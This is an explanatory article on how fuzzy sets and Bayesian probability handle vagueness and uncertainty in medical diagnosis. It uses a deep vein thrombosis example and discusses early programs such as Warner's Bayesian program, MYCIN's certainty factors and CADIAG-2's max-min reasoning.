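# Fuzzy Sets and Bayesian Probability in Medical Diagnosis

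## What is vague in a diagnosis, and what is uncertain?

Medical diagnosis means inferring which disease, if any, explains what a clinician finds in a patient. Clinicians describe many findings in words that have no sharp boundary, such as "severe swelling" or "moderate fever", and they usually have to act before they know whether the patient has the disease. Fuzzy set theory and probability theory both use numbers between 0 and 1, but in fuzzy set theory the number measures how well a word such as "severe" fits a case, while in probability theory it measures how strongly to expect that something is true, for instance that the patient has a blood clot. Researchers have built diagnostic methods on fuzzy sets since the late 1970s, and critics have long argued that probability is enough.

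In an invented case, a patient who has spent four days in bed has a temperature of 37.8 °C and one calf that measures 2.8 cm more around than the other. The clinician suspects deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein of the leg. The patient has no cancer, no tenderness along the veins, no earlier clot, and no other illness that would explain the swelling equally well. Pressing the skin leaves no dent.

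The suspicion is reasonable. *Does This Patient Have Deep Vein Thrombosis?* (Anand, Wells and colleagues, 1998) describes a review of 354 patients' charts in which swelling below the knee, recent immobility and fever were among five findings associated with a clot. But about three quarters of people with a suspected thrombosis turn out to have some other cause of leg pain. A wrong diagnosis is dangerous either way, because an untreated clot can travel to the lungs and kill, and the drugs that prevent this cause major bleeding in roughly 5% of the people who take them.

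### Four kinds of doubt

It can be unclear whether a patient has a fever even when the thermometer reading is not in doubt. In *Reasoning with graded information*, Vetterlein and Zamansky (2016) call a property vague when no sharp line separates it from its opposite, and they treat borderline cases as the characteristic sign of vagueness. Their example is high fever: nobody would use the term below about 38.5 °C, nobody would question it above about 39.5 °C, and the temperatures between are borderline. They remark that it may be hard to find medical descriptions that are not vague. In this sense, the word "fever" is vague, but the patient's temperature is not. If the temperature is 37.8 °C, no further fact about the patient would decide whether that counts as a fever. Similarly, no further fact would decide whether a difference of 2.8 cm counts as "severe swelling".

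A diagnosis of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, is close to crisp, meaning that it is either true or false of the patient with nothing in between. The clinician is uncertain which it is, and tests reduce that uncertainty. Halstensen, Hardeland and colleagues (2024), in *Development and internal validation of a simple clinical score*, report on 1,312 patients who came to a Norwegian emergency department with a suspected thrombosis. Of these, 261 (20%) had one. The patients also had a blood test for D-dimer, a protein fragment that clots release as they break down. Among the 389 with a low result, 3 had a thrombosis, compared with 258 (28%) of the 923 with a raised result. An ultrasound scan then showed which patients with a raised result had a clot. In this scan, the examiner presses on the vein, and a vein that will not flatten has a clot in it.

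A normal ultrasound does not always rule out a clot. When the clinical picture pointed strongly to a clot but the ultrasound was normal, Anand and colleagues put the remaining chance of thrombosis at 24%. They advise going on to venography, the reference standard, which is an X-ray of the veins after an injection of dye. The patient either has a clot or does not, and each test brings the clinician closer to knowing which.

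None of these tests can show whether the calf is severely swollen. If the scan shows a clot, the calf is still 2.8 cm larger than the other one, and "severe" describes it no better or worse than before. Measuring the leg to the nearest tenth of a millimetre would not help either. Defining "severe" as a difference of 3 cm or more would give an answer, but the answer would come from the definition. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, dispute this account of vagueness and hold that words like "severe" have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate, so vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Even if they are right, examining the patient would not reveal the boundary, so the two kinds of question still differ for a clinician.

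The 2.8 cm reading may itself be wrong. For *Self-measured leg circumference for the detection of lymphedema* (2025), Larsen, Jensen and colleagues had 39 men measure their own legs with a tape in hospital and again at home a day or two later. At 10 cm below the kneecap, the typical random error of a single reading was 0.8 cm on the right leg and 1.6 cm on the left. Trained examiners are more precise. For *Intra-observer and inter-observer reliability of leg circumference measurement among six observers* (2017), Bakar, Özdemir and colleagues had six physiotherapists measure 58 legs of healthy young men, and the coefficient of agreement at the widest part of the calf was 0.98 out of 1. That coefficient makes the tape look slightly more precise than it is, because it compares the error with the variation between legs, which was large. Working back from the spread in their data gives an error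 of about 0.4 cm per reading, still twice the gap between 2.8 and 3.0 cm. Measurement error is also a form of uncertainty, about a length instead of a disease, and averaging several readings reduces it.

Observers can disagree as well. In the first round of that study, one physiotherapist recorded the lowest average at eight of the nine places on the leg. A steady bias like this is fairly harmless here, since it largely cancels when the same person measures both calves and subtracts. Other disagreements would remain even if the measurements were perfect. Two clinicians can accept the same 2.8 cm measurement, yet one writes "severe" in the notes and the other writes "moderate". Neither is wrong about the leg, because the words are vague enough to allow both descriptions. Clinicians can also differ in judgement. The Wells score, a checklist for suspected thrombosis developed by the physician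 Philip Wells and colleagues, has an item on whether another diagnosis is at least as likely as a clot. Halstensen and colleagues point out that the answer often depends on the assessor's experience and willingness to take risks.

### Fuzzy sets and membership functions

In an ordinary set, each thing either belongs or doesn't. The set of temperatures above 38 °C, for example, contains 38.1 °C and excludes 37.9 °C. In a fuzzy set, things can belong to a degree between 0 and 1, called the degree of membership. The membership function is the curve that assigns this degree to each measured value.

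For "fever", Ciabattoni, Picado Muiño and colleagues (2012), in *Formal approaches to rule-based systems in medicine*, take a temperature below about 37.5 °C as clearly no fever and one above about 38.5 °C as clearly fever, and they give 37.8 °C a value of 0.3. A straight line between the two endpoints yields the same figure:

- Degree of "fever" = temperature − 37.5, for temperatures from 37.5 to 38.5 °C; 0 below that range and 1 above it.
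- Degree of "severe swelling" = (difference between calves − 1) ÷ 3, for differences from 1 to 4 cm; 0 below that range and 1 above it.

The patient and the swelling ramp are both invented. The patient's temperature of 37.8 °C gives a degree of membership in "fever" of 37.8 − 37.5 = 0.3, and the difference of 2.8 cm gives a degree of membership in "severe swelling" of 1.8 ÷ 3 = 0.6.

The 0.3 is neither a 30% chance that the patient has a fever nor a measure of doubt about the thermometer. Ciabattoni and colleagues are careful about this when they discuss CADIAG-2, a diagnostic program for internal medicine from Vienna that holds some 600 fuzzy sets. The user's input comes from a precise body temperature, and only the word that the program attaches to it is vague, though people often assume that a "fuzzy" program takes in vague information.

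There is also no single correct ramp. Vetterlein and Zamansky's ramp for *high* fever starts to rise at 38.5 °C, where the ramp for "fever" reaches 1, so this patient has a fever to degree 0.3 and a high fever to degree 0. Dubois and Prade (1993), in *A fuzzy relation-based extension of Reggia's relational model for diagnosis*, read "high fever" as something like "close to 40". Justifying one curve over another is the problem of calibration, which is even harder when no instrument measures the quantity on the horizontal axis. One psychiatric questionnaire, for example, asks patients to rate "I feel down and depressed" on a five-step scale from 0 to 4, so they in effect report the degree directly.

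### Probability and conditional probability

A probability applies to a crisp statement, such as "this patient has a deep vein thrombosis". A value of 0 means that the statement is certainly false, 1 means that it is certainly true, and values in between measure how strongly to expect it. A probability can be read as a frequency. For example, 261 of the 1,312 Norwegian patients had a thrombosis, so the probability for a patient drawn at random from that group is about 0.2. It can also be read as a degree of belief, which is how strongly a particular person expects the statement to be true, given their evidence. Clinicians need the second reading because a single patient has no frequency, but they generally hope that their degrees of belief match the frequencies.

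A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another holds. Calculating it means counting only the cases that meet the condition. Among the 261 Norwegian patients with a thrombosis, 113 had one calf more than 3 cm larger than the other, so the probability of that swelling given thrombosis was 113 ÷ 261, or 43%. Among the 342 patients with that swelling, the same 113 had a thrombosis, so the probability of thrombosis given the swelling was 113 ÷ 342, or 33%. The swelling is informative, because only 148 of the 970 patients without it, or 15%, had a thrombosis. A textbook is likely to state how often the disease produces the sign, while a clinician wants to know how often patients with the sign have the disease. Bayes' theorem is the rule for converting the first probability into the second.

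The researchers could make these counts only because they had defined "calf swelling" in advance as more than 3 cm. Counting patients with severe swelling would also require deciding first how much swelling is severe.

### What a cutoff does at its edge

The 3 cm comes from the Wells score. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses a version, given in its *Quality statement 3* (2013), in which a clinician adds one point for each of nine findings, including having recently been bedridden for 3 days or more and calf swelling "at least 3 cm larger than asymptomatic side". The clinician subtracts two points if another diagnosis is at least as likely. A total of 2 or more means thrombosis is "likely", and 1 or less means it is "unlikely".

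The patient gets one point for the days in bed and none for the calf, so the total is 1. If the calf had measured 2 mm more, making it 3.0 cm larger than the other, the total would have been 2. The flow chart in NICE's *Suspected DVT* recommends that a patient with 2 points have an ultrasound scan within 4 hours, or within 24 hours with a D-dimer test and anticoagulant drugs in the meantime. A patient with 1 point has the D-dimer test first, and if it is negative, the clinician considers other diagnoses without a scan.

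Sources also word the cutoff differently. Anand and colleagues and BMJ Best Practice, an online reference for clinicians, both require a difference of more than 3 cm, so a difference of exactly 3 cm earns a point in NICE's table but not in theirs. The 1998 review sometimes refers to the calf's diameter, whereas BMJ Best Practice specifies circumference. An extra 3 cm of diameter would add more than 9 cm to the circumference, so everyone must mean circumference.

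| Difference between calves | Point if "at least 3 cm" | Point if "more than 3 cm" | Degree of "severe swelling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.8 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3.0 cm | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3.1 cm | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 4.0 cm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cutoff treats differences of 1.0 and 2.8 cm the same, and likewise 3.1 and 8 cm. Measurement error makes this worse near the cutoff. The smaller of the two error figures from the men who measured their own legs is 0.8 cm. If each calf reading has an independent, normally distributed error with that standard deviation, the error in the difference between calves has a standard deviation of about 1.1 cm. A patient whose true difference is 2.8 cm would then measure 3.0 cm or more over 40% of the time. With the physiotherapists' error of 0.4 cm, this would still happen more than a third of the time. On the ramp, the same 0.2 cm error moves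 the degree only from 0.60 to 0.67.

This problem is less serious than it looks. Clinicians can apply a cutoff in seconds, and the score as a whole does separate patients by risk. In the Norwegian group, 8.2% of those with an "unlikely" score had a thrombosis, against 30.8% of those with a "likely" one. The D-dimer blood test also catches most of the thromboses in patients who score "unlikely". Of the 271 patients with an "unlikely" score and a low D-dimer, 2 had a thrombosis. A ramp only postpones the need for a cutoff, because the clinician eventually has to use the degrees to decide whether to order an ultrasound scan.

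### Two numbers on one scale

Suppose the D-dimer is very high and the clinician, weighing all the evidence, puts the probability of thrombosis at 0.6. The notes then contain the number 0.6 twice, once for how well "severe" describes the calf and once for how strongly the clinician expects a clot. An ultrasound scan would move the probability towards 0 or 1 but leave the other number unchanged.

Diagnostic programs have used both sorts of number side by side for decades. CADIAG-2 uses one number for how far a symptom applies and another for how certain it is that a disease is present. Ciabattoni and colleagues concede that there is no unique way to explain what the disease numbers mean. Dubois and Prade complain that researchers often mistakenly used methods suited to graded intensity to handle uncertainty. They argue that even subtracting from 1 means something different in the two cases.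 A strong fit with "high fever" is a weak fit with "not high fever". But if a finding is either present or absent and nobody has checked, having little certainty that it is present does not make it fairly certain that it is absent.

That difference concerns a single number, but a diagnosis draws on several findings. Anyone who uses numbers to make one has to combine them, check them against experience and act on the result. Do 0.6 "severe" and 0.6 "probable" behave alike in these steps?

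## Why were fuzzy sets proposed for medicine?

The first computer programs for diagnosis used only probabilities. Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, argued that logic and probability could describe how physicians reason, at a time when few clinicians knew much about either. Others soon built programs on this idea, and most of the complaints about these programs concerned numbers that nobody had. Fuzzy sets addressed a different complaint, that a program had to treat a word like "severe" as simply true or false of a patient.

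### Diagnosis by Bayes' theorem

*A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (Warner, Toronto and colleagues, 1961) described a program for diagnosing heart defects present from birth. It distinguished 33 diagnoses, one of them "normal", using 50 findings that a physician ticked on a form. The program used a table of the share of referred patients who had each disease and the probability of each finding in each disease. These figures came from published reports, 1,035 of the researchers' own patients and, for rare defects, what they expected from the physiology.

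They illustrate the calculation with two made-up diseases and three findings:

| | Share of patients | Finding 1 | Finding 2 | Finding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Disease B | 0.77 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose a patient has findings 1 and 3 but not finding 2. For disease A, the program multiplies the share of patients who have A by the probabilities that a patient with A has finding 1, lacks finding 2, and has finding 3: 0.23 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) × 0.6 = 0.004. For disease B, the product is 0.77 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.246. Dividing each product by the sum of the two gives a probability of about 2% for A and 98% for B.

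In 36 real patients, the program's most probable diagnosis was right at least as often as the diagnoses of three experienced cardiologists. Warner and colleagues thought 36 cases were too few to measure the program's accuracy.

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues ran a larger test in Leeds in 1971, with 304 patients who had sudden abdominal pain. Their program used Bayes' theorem to choose among seven diagnoses. Its top choice matched the final diagnosis in 279 patients (91.8%), compared with 242 (79.6%) for the most senior clinician who saw each patient. Among the 85 patients with appendicitis, the program classified 84 correctly and the senior clinicians classified 75 correctly.

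The program then spread. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared periods before and after eight centres adopted it, covering 16,737 patients in all. Diagnostic accuracy rose from about 45% to 65%. The calculation was probably not the only cause. In a 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, Hasman notes that clinicians seemed to do better simply by filling in the program's structured form, probably because it made them collect more of the relevant facts.

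### Missing numbers

In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, J. Barclay Adams lists complaints about Bayesian diagnosis that were familiar by 1976. Researchers rarely had enough data to estimate the probabilities. They tried to get around this by treating findings as independent, often without knowing how much error this caused. Even then, a realistic program needed an unmanageable number of estimates.

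Warner's program could multiply probabilities because it assumed that findings were independent. Without that assumption, a program needs a probability for every combination of findings, and ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 combinations. With it, the heart program needed 1,650 probabilities, one for each of 50 findings in each of 33 diagnoses. The drawback is that findings that tend to occur together are counted twice. If a form had separate boxes for a swollen calf and a swollen leg, one swelling would count as two pieces of evidence. Warner and colleagues knew this, and they gave no separate box to clubbing, a thickening of the fingertips, because it occurs in the same patients as severe cyanosis, a blue colour of the skin.

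The obvious way to fill the gaps was to ask experts, but Adams writes that most physicians are not used to thinking about diseases in terms of probability ratios. They would more willingly decide whether a finding counts for or against a disease and then give it a weight from 0 to 10. Their reluctance was reasonable, since Hasman reports that the Leeds team's program performed significantly worse when the team replaced its frequencies with clinicians' estimates of them.

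### Certainty factors

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised on bacterial infections using weights of roughly this sort instead of probabilities. It stored its knowledge as rules. A rule might state that an organism that stains gram-positive and grows in clumps may be *Staphylococcus*. Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which measured how much the evidence should change belief in the conclusion. Two findings that favour the same conclusion, with factors *a* and *b*, have a combined factor of *a* + *b* − *ab*, so factors of 0.5 and 0.75 give 0.875.

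Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan presented the certainty factor as an alternative to probability theory, although they defined it in terms of probabilities. When evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis, the factor is the increase divided by the largest increase possible. Adams pointed out that MYCIN, which ranked hypotheses by their certainty factors, could therefore put a less probable hypothesis first. If evidence raises the probability of infection A from 0.8 to 0.9, A's factor is 0.5. If the same evidence raises the probability of infection B from 0.2 to 0.8, B's factor is 0.75, so MYCIN would rank B above A even though A is more probable. Adams also showed that the rule for combining factors follows from ordinary probability theory if the findings are independent.

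Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, which first circulated in the mid-1980s, found a worse problem with the definition, which is that the result depends on the order of the evidence. For a hypothesis with an initial probability of 0.4, one finding with a factor of 0.7 and another with a factor of −0.5, the final probability is 0.41 if the favourable finding is considered first and 0.76 if it is considered last.

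Heckerman therefore dropped the definition and kept the requirements that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted certainty factors to meet. For example, the order of the evidence must not matter, a factor of 0 must change nothing, and a factor of 1 must make the disease certain. Numbers that combine in this way can be rescaled so that combining them means adding them. If the factor must also depend only on the probabilities before and after the evidence, the quantity being added must be the change in the logarithm of the odds. Every such factor is then a rescaled likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is with the disease than without it.

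One rescaling reproduces MYCIN's rule for combining findings exactly. For a finding that favours the disease, it is:

- Certainty factor = 1 − (1 ÷ likelihood ratio).

Among the Norwegian patients with suspected thrombosis, 43% of those with a clot and 22% of those without one had a calf more than 3 cm larger than the other. This finding has a likelihood ratio of about 2, so its certainty factor is about 0.5. An independent finding with a ratio of 4 would have a factor of 0.75. MYCIN's rule combines the two factors into 0.875, which is 1 − 1/8. The 8 is the product of the two likelihood ratios, which Bayes' theorem also uses.

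This probabilistic interpretation holds only if findings are independent both among patients with the disease and among patients without it, so certainty factors rest on the same assumption that people had criticised in the Bayesian programs. The interpretation also does not cover all of MYCIN. When an uncertain conclusion served as evidence for a further one, MYCIN used a formula that no probabilistic interpretation can reproduce, because it ignores what would follow if the first conclusion were false. Certainty factors therefore had little advantage over probability, except that they gave experts an easier question to answer.

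Bayesian networks later did more to reduce the problem of missing probabilities. They specify which findings and diseases depend directly on which others, so they can represent known dependencies without a probability for every combination. They still need some probabilities, but usually far fewer. They also allow a patient to have several diseases at once.

### Boxes with no middle

A physician has to decide whether to tick a box marked "severe", since no network can make that judgement. Warner's form had separate boxes for mild and severe cyanosis, and the physician could tick only one. Such yes-or-no judgements can considerably change the probability of a diagnosis. One patient reported breathlessness when lying flat, and the program gave a probability of 0.83 for a narrowed outlet from the heart to the lungs, which surgery later confirmed. Without the tick for breathlessness, the probability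 would have been 0.97.

Warner and colleagues suspected that five of their findings, including breathlessness when lying flat and easy fatigue, did as much harm as good, partly because it was hard to say whether a patient had them. Their remedy was to keep only the most objective findings, even if they lost some detail. Similarly, the Leeds team tested how differently clinicians interpreted each item, left out those with the most disagreement and defined the others precisely. Even so, in two of the 304 cases the clinicians could not agree on what to enter, and the program gave no diagnosis. Hasman adds that clinicians at other hospitals understood some of the terms differently, which could make the program dangerous there until those clinicians had been trained.

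Some of this is ordinary disagreement, and training does reduce it. But a precise definition has the same problem near its cutoff as the 3 cm rule for calves. If the difference is 2.8 cm, a physician using a Warner-style form must either tick "severe swelling" or leave it blank. A probabilistic program could take the 2.8 cm as its input instead, but then it would have to translate any knowledge that doctors had stated in words before using it.

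### Zadeh's suggestion

Long before they had computers, doctors had noticed that actual patients did not fit neatly into textbook categories. Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician and philosopher, argued in 1926 that medicine has its own style of thinking because it studies irregular cases. He saw disease types as idealised pictures that real cases resemble but never match completely, though he offered no mathematics for this idea.

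Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, came to fuzzy sets from system theory. He introduced them in a 1965 paper and later described the theory as a tool for systems too complex or too ill-defined for conventional analysis. In 1969 he suggested that a fuzzy set could represent a disease through its relation to "symptoms which in themselves are fuzzy in nature", as quoted by Dragović, Turajlić and colleagues (2015) in *A Boolean Consistent Fuzzy Inference System for Diagnosing Diseases*. Steimann (2001) recounts in *On the use and usefulness of fuzzy sets in medical AI* that Zadeh expected diagnosis to be the theory's most likely application.

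The suggestion is easy to accept for symptoms. A physician can record a patient's swelling as severe to degree 0.6 without assigning it to a fixed category. It is less obvious that diseases should be fuzzy too. The Iranian-German physician and philosopher Kazem Sadegh-Zadeh took the idea furthest, treating health itself as a matter of degree, so that a person can be somewhat healthy and somewhat ill at once. This suits high blood pressure and depression, which have no sharp boundary with normal life, but it suits thrombosis poorly, because a small clot, though less dangerous than a large one, is still a clot.

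*A Fuzzy Logical Model of Computer Assisted Medical Diagnosis* (1980) gives two reasons to call diseases fuzzy. Sharp boundaries between diseases are rare, and a patient with several diseases at once does not show the usual pattern of any of them. Only the lack of sharp boundaries is vagueness. Two sharply defined diseases can disrupt each other's patterns, and a program that allows for both being present can handle this with probabilities alone.

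Kuncheva and Steimann (1999), in *Fuzzy diagnosis*, list four things that a patient's degree of membership in a disease might mean: how typical the case is, how severe the disease is, how much the evidence supports the diagnosis, or how probable the diagnosis is. Typicality and severity come in degrees. Support and probability are about whether the patient has the disease, which the Bayesian programs were already trying to answer.

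### Variables whose values are words

Zadeh (1973), in *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems*, proposed using "linguistic" variables, whose values are words, in place of numerical ones or alongside them. For example, a patient's temperature of 37.8 °C can also be described with values such as "normal", "fever" and "high fever", each of which is a fuzzy set of thermometer readings. An expert can then write a rule in ordinary words, such as "if the swelling is severe and the patient has a fever, suspect a clot", and a program can calculate how well the patient fits it.

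A word such as "high" can reflect a patient's context as well as the measurement. Kuncheva and Steimann give the example of a systolic blood pressure of 145 mmHg, which might be "medium" to degree 0.4 and "high" to degree 0.6. Whether "high" is the right word depends on the patient's usual pressure, the expert asked, and the situation, since a pressure that counts as high during anaesthesia may be normal elsewhere. They argue that "high" can still be more adequate than the number. This is plausible when the word sums up a judgement about a particular patient, but a program that applies the same membership curve to every patient loses that advantage.

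Some doctors were enthusiastic about fuzzy sets. Steimann quotes Kalmanson and Stegall, who told readers of the *American Journal of Cardiology* in 1975 that heart research suffered from inadequate approaches rather than inadequate technology, and that fuzzy sets were worth trying. Steimann explains their appeal more modestly. Fuzzy programs are mostly continuous, so similar patients get similar results, and a slight change in a patient changes the result only slightly. Programs with cutoffs cannot guarantee this. But interest grew slowly. Steimann found 191 articles on fuzzy sets in the medical database MEDLINE for 1965 to 1995, and judged their acceptance moderate compared with that of other formal methods. Many articles in technical journals only named medicine as a suitable field and left the testing to others.

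Zadeh's suggestion still needed a method for getting from fuzzy symptoms to a disease. In the late 1970s, Elie Sanchez proposed using a fuzzy relation, a table that gives a degree for each pairing of a symptom with a disease. The Viennese CADIAG programs also used fuzzy relations. For the same symptoms and diseases, such a table has as many entries as Warner's, and somebody still had to supply them all. The entries were also less clear in meaning, because 0.6 could stand for the strength of the symptom or for how certain the disease is to produce it. Dubois and Prade accuse researchers of confusing these two things.

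## How does a fuzzy system reach a diagnosis?

Even with a table that links symptoms to diseases by degrees, a program needs a procedure for getting from a patient's findings to a diagnosis. Klaus-Peter Adlassnig and colleagues developed one such program, CADIAG-2, at the University of Vienna from around 1980, and published its procedure and their test results. The earlier CADIAG-1 treated every finding as present, absent or unknown and applied if-then rules using ordinary logic. CADIAG-2 kept the rules but attached degrees to the findings, the rules and the diagnoses.

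### From measurements to degrees

*Fuzzy Set Theory in Medicine* (Adlassnig, 1984) gives the example of a laboratory that reports a potassium level of 5.3 mmol/l. The program's fuzzy interpreter compares this number with five descriptions, from "greatly decreased" through "normal" to "greatly increased". The level counts as "increased" to degree 0.60 and as "greatly increased" to degree 0. The rules then use these degrees instead of the 5.3.

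Many findings do not come from measurements. The 1980 design in *A Fuzzy Logical Model of Computer Assisted Medical Diagnosis* gave curves to laboratory values but recorded a headache only as present or absent, because calculating a number for "severe headache" did not seem practical. In CADIAG-2, however, the patient or doctor judges how well a description such as "strong abdominal pain" fits, and the program uses that judgement as the degree, as Vetterlein and Ciabattoni explain in *On the (fuzzy) logical content of CADIAG-2*. The number for pain then looks just like the number for potassium, although it does not come from a curve.

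The clinician can also leave a finding blank if nobody has checked for it, whereas entering 0 means that the finding is definitely absent.

### Two numbers for each rule

A rule in CADIAG-2 links a finding to a disease with two numbers. The frequency of occurrence is how often patients with the disease have the finding. The strength of confirmation is how strongly the finding points to the disease. Experts can supply both in words, which the program translates into numbers. "Often" covers frequencies from 0.68 to 0.82 and becomes 0.75. "Weak" covers strengths from 0.18 to 0.32 and becomes 0.25. The 1980 design had a longer scale of thirteen terms, including "very seldom" and "very very seldom".

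How often a finding occurs in a disease can differ widely from how strongly it confirms the disease, so a single number could not express both. Tophi, which are lumps of uric acid crystals under the skin, "seldom" occur in gout (0.25), but they "always" confirm it (1.00). An abnormal ultrasound scan of the pancreas occurs "often" in pancreatic cancer (0.75) but is only "weak" confirmation (0.25), since other diseases also make the scan abnormal.

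Adlassnig also defines both numbers as proportions that a hospital can calculate from its records, so they need not come from experts. The frequency is the number of patients with both the finding and the disease divided by the number with the disease, and the strength is the same count divided by the number with the finding. These are the two conditional probabilities that the Norwegian thrombosis data illustrated. In those data, a rule from "one calf more than 3 cm larger" to thrombosis would have a frequency of 0.43 and a strength of 0.33, both "medium" on CADIAG-2's scale. When the Viennese group counted patients for a vague finding, they added up degrees, so a patient with severe swelling to degree 0.6 counted as 0.6 of a patient.

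The numbers in the table are therefore closely related to those in a Bayesian program. CADIAG-2 differs mostly in how it combines them.

### Max-min composition

For "and", CADIAG-2 takes the minimum of the degrees, for "or" the maximum, and for "not" it subtracts from 1. A rule passes on the smaller of two numbers, its own strength and the degree to which the patient has the finding. If several rules point to the same disease, the largest result wins. Zadeh had proposed this way of reasoning in general, and Sanchez brought it into medical diagnosis. Its name is max-min composition:

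- Degree for disease D = the maximum, over all findings S, of min(degree to which the patient has S, strength with which S confirms D).

Vetterlein and Ciabattoni illustrate one step with a rule that links "suspicion of liver metastases", based on feeling the liver, to pancreatic cancer with strength 0.55. The program gives pancreatic cancer the smaller of two numbers, the rule's strength and the degree of suspicion. A clear suspicion therefore gives 0.55, as does a suspicion of degree 0.7, and a suspicion of degree 0.2 gives 0.2. With no suspicion, the program does not use the rule.

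The result depends heavily on the rule's strength, and it is not obvious what that strength should be. *A Formal Logical Framework for Cadiag-2*, by Ciabattoni, Vetterlein and Adlassnig, lists the same rule with a strength of 0.30. With that strength, a clear suspicion would give 0.30 instead of 0.55.

Now take the patient with the swollen calf, and two invented rules:

- If the swelling is severe, suspect thrombosis, with strength 0.4.
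- If the patient has recently been in bed for 3 days or more, suspect thrombosis, with strength 0.3.

The patient has severe swelling to degree 0.6 and meets the bed-rest condition to degree 1. The degree for thrombosis is max(min(0.6, 0.4), min(1, 0.3)) = max(0.4, 0.3) = 0.4.

The bed rest has added nothing, since the result would be 0.4 without it. More swelling would add nothing either. The table gives the result for other calf measurements in a patient who has had the same bed rest:

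| Difference between calves | Degree of "severe swelling" | Swelling rule | Bed-rest rule | Degree for thrombosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 cm | 0 | not used | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.9 cm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2.2 cm | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2.8 cm | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4.0 cm | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The result changes only between 1.9 and 2.2 cm of swelling. Below that range the bed-rest rule determines the result, and above it the strength of the swelling rule limits it. The ramp for "severe swelling" runs from 1 to 4 cm, but only these 3 mm affect the result in this case, which is less than the physiotherapists' typical error of 4 mm on a single calf reading. The fuzzy system avoids the jump at 3 cm, but it loses most of the information in the ramp.

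The method works this way in general, not just with the invented numbers. Ciabattoni and colleagues take two rules from CADIAG-2 for osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint. Pain on the first steps in the morning supports the diagnosis with a strength of 0.4, and an earlier operation to cut and realign the bone supports it with a strength of 0.2. A patient with both gets 0.4, the same as a patient with only the pain.

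Taking the maximum avoids counting related findings twice, as the Bayesian programs and MYCIN could. If "swollen calf" and "swollen leg" both point to thrombosis with strength 0.4, the result is 0.4 however many findings describe the same swelling. But the maximum also ignores a second finding that is independent.

Taking the maximum also makes the program's diagnoses easy to explain. CADIAG-2 can list the findings and rules behind each diagnosis, which Ciabattoni, Vetterlein and Adlassnig consider an advantage over probabilistic programs, whose reasoning they find harder for users to follow. For this patient, the explanation needs only the one rule that produced the 0.4. A Bayesian program would have to report a product of many factors.

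### Rules for combinations

When two findings are stronger evidence together than separately, an expert can write a rule for the pair. Suppose an expert adds a rule that severe swelling together with recent bed rest suggests thrombosis with strength 0.5. The patient meets this combined condition to degree min(0.6, 1) = 0.6, so the rule gives min(0.6, 0.5) = 0.5, and the degree for thrombosis rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

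One of CADIAG-2's many rules of this sort is for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. It requires lower back pain, limited movement of the lower spine, reduced chest expansion, male sex and an age between 20 and 40, and its strength is 0.90. Because "and" is the minimum, the patient meets the rule's condition only to the degree of the weakest of the five findings. A man of 30 with severe back pain, a stiff spine and only slightly reduced chest expansion (degree 0.2) gets 0.2 from this rule.

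Some diseases have criteria of the form "at least two of these three". CADIAG-2 can express this with the same operations, by taking the minimum of each pair of findings and then the maximum of those minimums. The result is always the second-largest degree, so findings present to degrees 1, 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.6.

But someone has to write down each combination. Ten findings can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, almost the same number that made Bayesian programs impractical without the independence assumption. The Viennese experts could choose the combinations that medicine already recognises, and the system uses the maximum for all the others.

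### Confirmed, possible and excluded

CADIAG-2 classifies a diagnosis as confirmed when its result is exactly 1.00. This requires a finding that is fully present and a rule with a strength of 1.00, such as tophi for gout. A diagnosis with a result between 0.10 and 0.99 is classified as possible. CADIAG-2 does not show results below 0.10, a cutoff Adlassnig chose as a rule of thumb to remove diagnoses with very little evidence. The 1980 design was stricter. It took the smaller of two results, one calculated from strengths and the other from frequencies, and offered a "diagnostic hint" only if this was at least 0.5. The patient's 0.4 for thrombosis counts as possible in CADIAG-2 but would not have produced a hint in the 1980 design.

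Excluding a disease uses the frequencies. CADIAG-2 rules a disease out if the patient clearly has a finding that never occurs with it, or clearly lacks a finding that always does. A positive test for rheumatoid factor, an antibody in the blood, excludes "seronegative" rheumatoid arthritis, because that term means arthritis without the antibody. Felty's syndrome consists of rheumatoid arthritis, an enlarged spleen and a low white cell count, so the clear absence of any of the three excludes it. Written as formulas, both cases are again max-min compositions:

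- Finding present that should be absent: the maximum over S of min(degree of S, 1 − frequency of S in D).
- Finding absent that should be present: the maximum over S of min(1 − degree of S, frequency of S in D).

The program excludes the disease only if one of these equals 1.00, and it ignores lower values. The invented patient has no tenderness along the veins. If tenderness occurs "often" in thrombosis, the second formula gives min(1, 0.75) = 0.75, and the degree for thrombosis stays at 0.4. Warner's heart program, by contrast, multiplied in a factor for every absent finding, so an absence could count against a disease without ruling it out. In *Möbius Transform for CADIAG-2*, Hájek and Nguyen (1995) proposed fixing this gap in CADIAG-2 by adding a second set of weights for evidence against a disease. They left open what the results mean when the weights are relative frequencies.

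Exclusion also brings back a sharp cutoff. If a rheumatoid factor test is positive to degree 1, CADIAG-2 removes seronegative arthritis from the list, but at degree 0.99 the rule has no effect. Nearly identical patients can therefore get different results, even though one of the main attractions of fuzzy programs was that similar patients get similar results.

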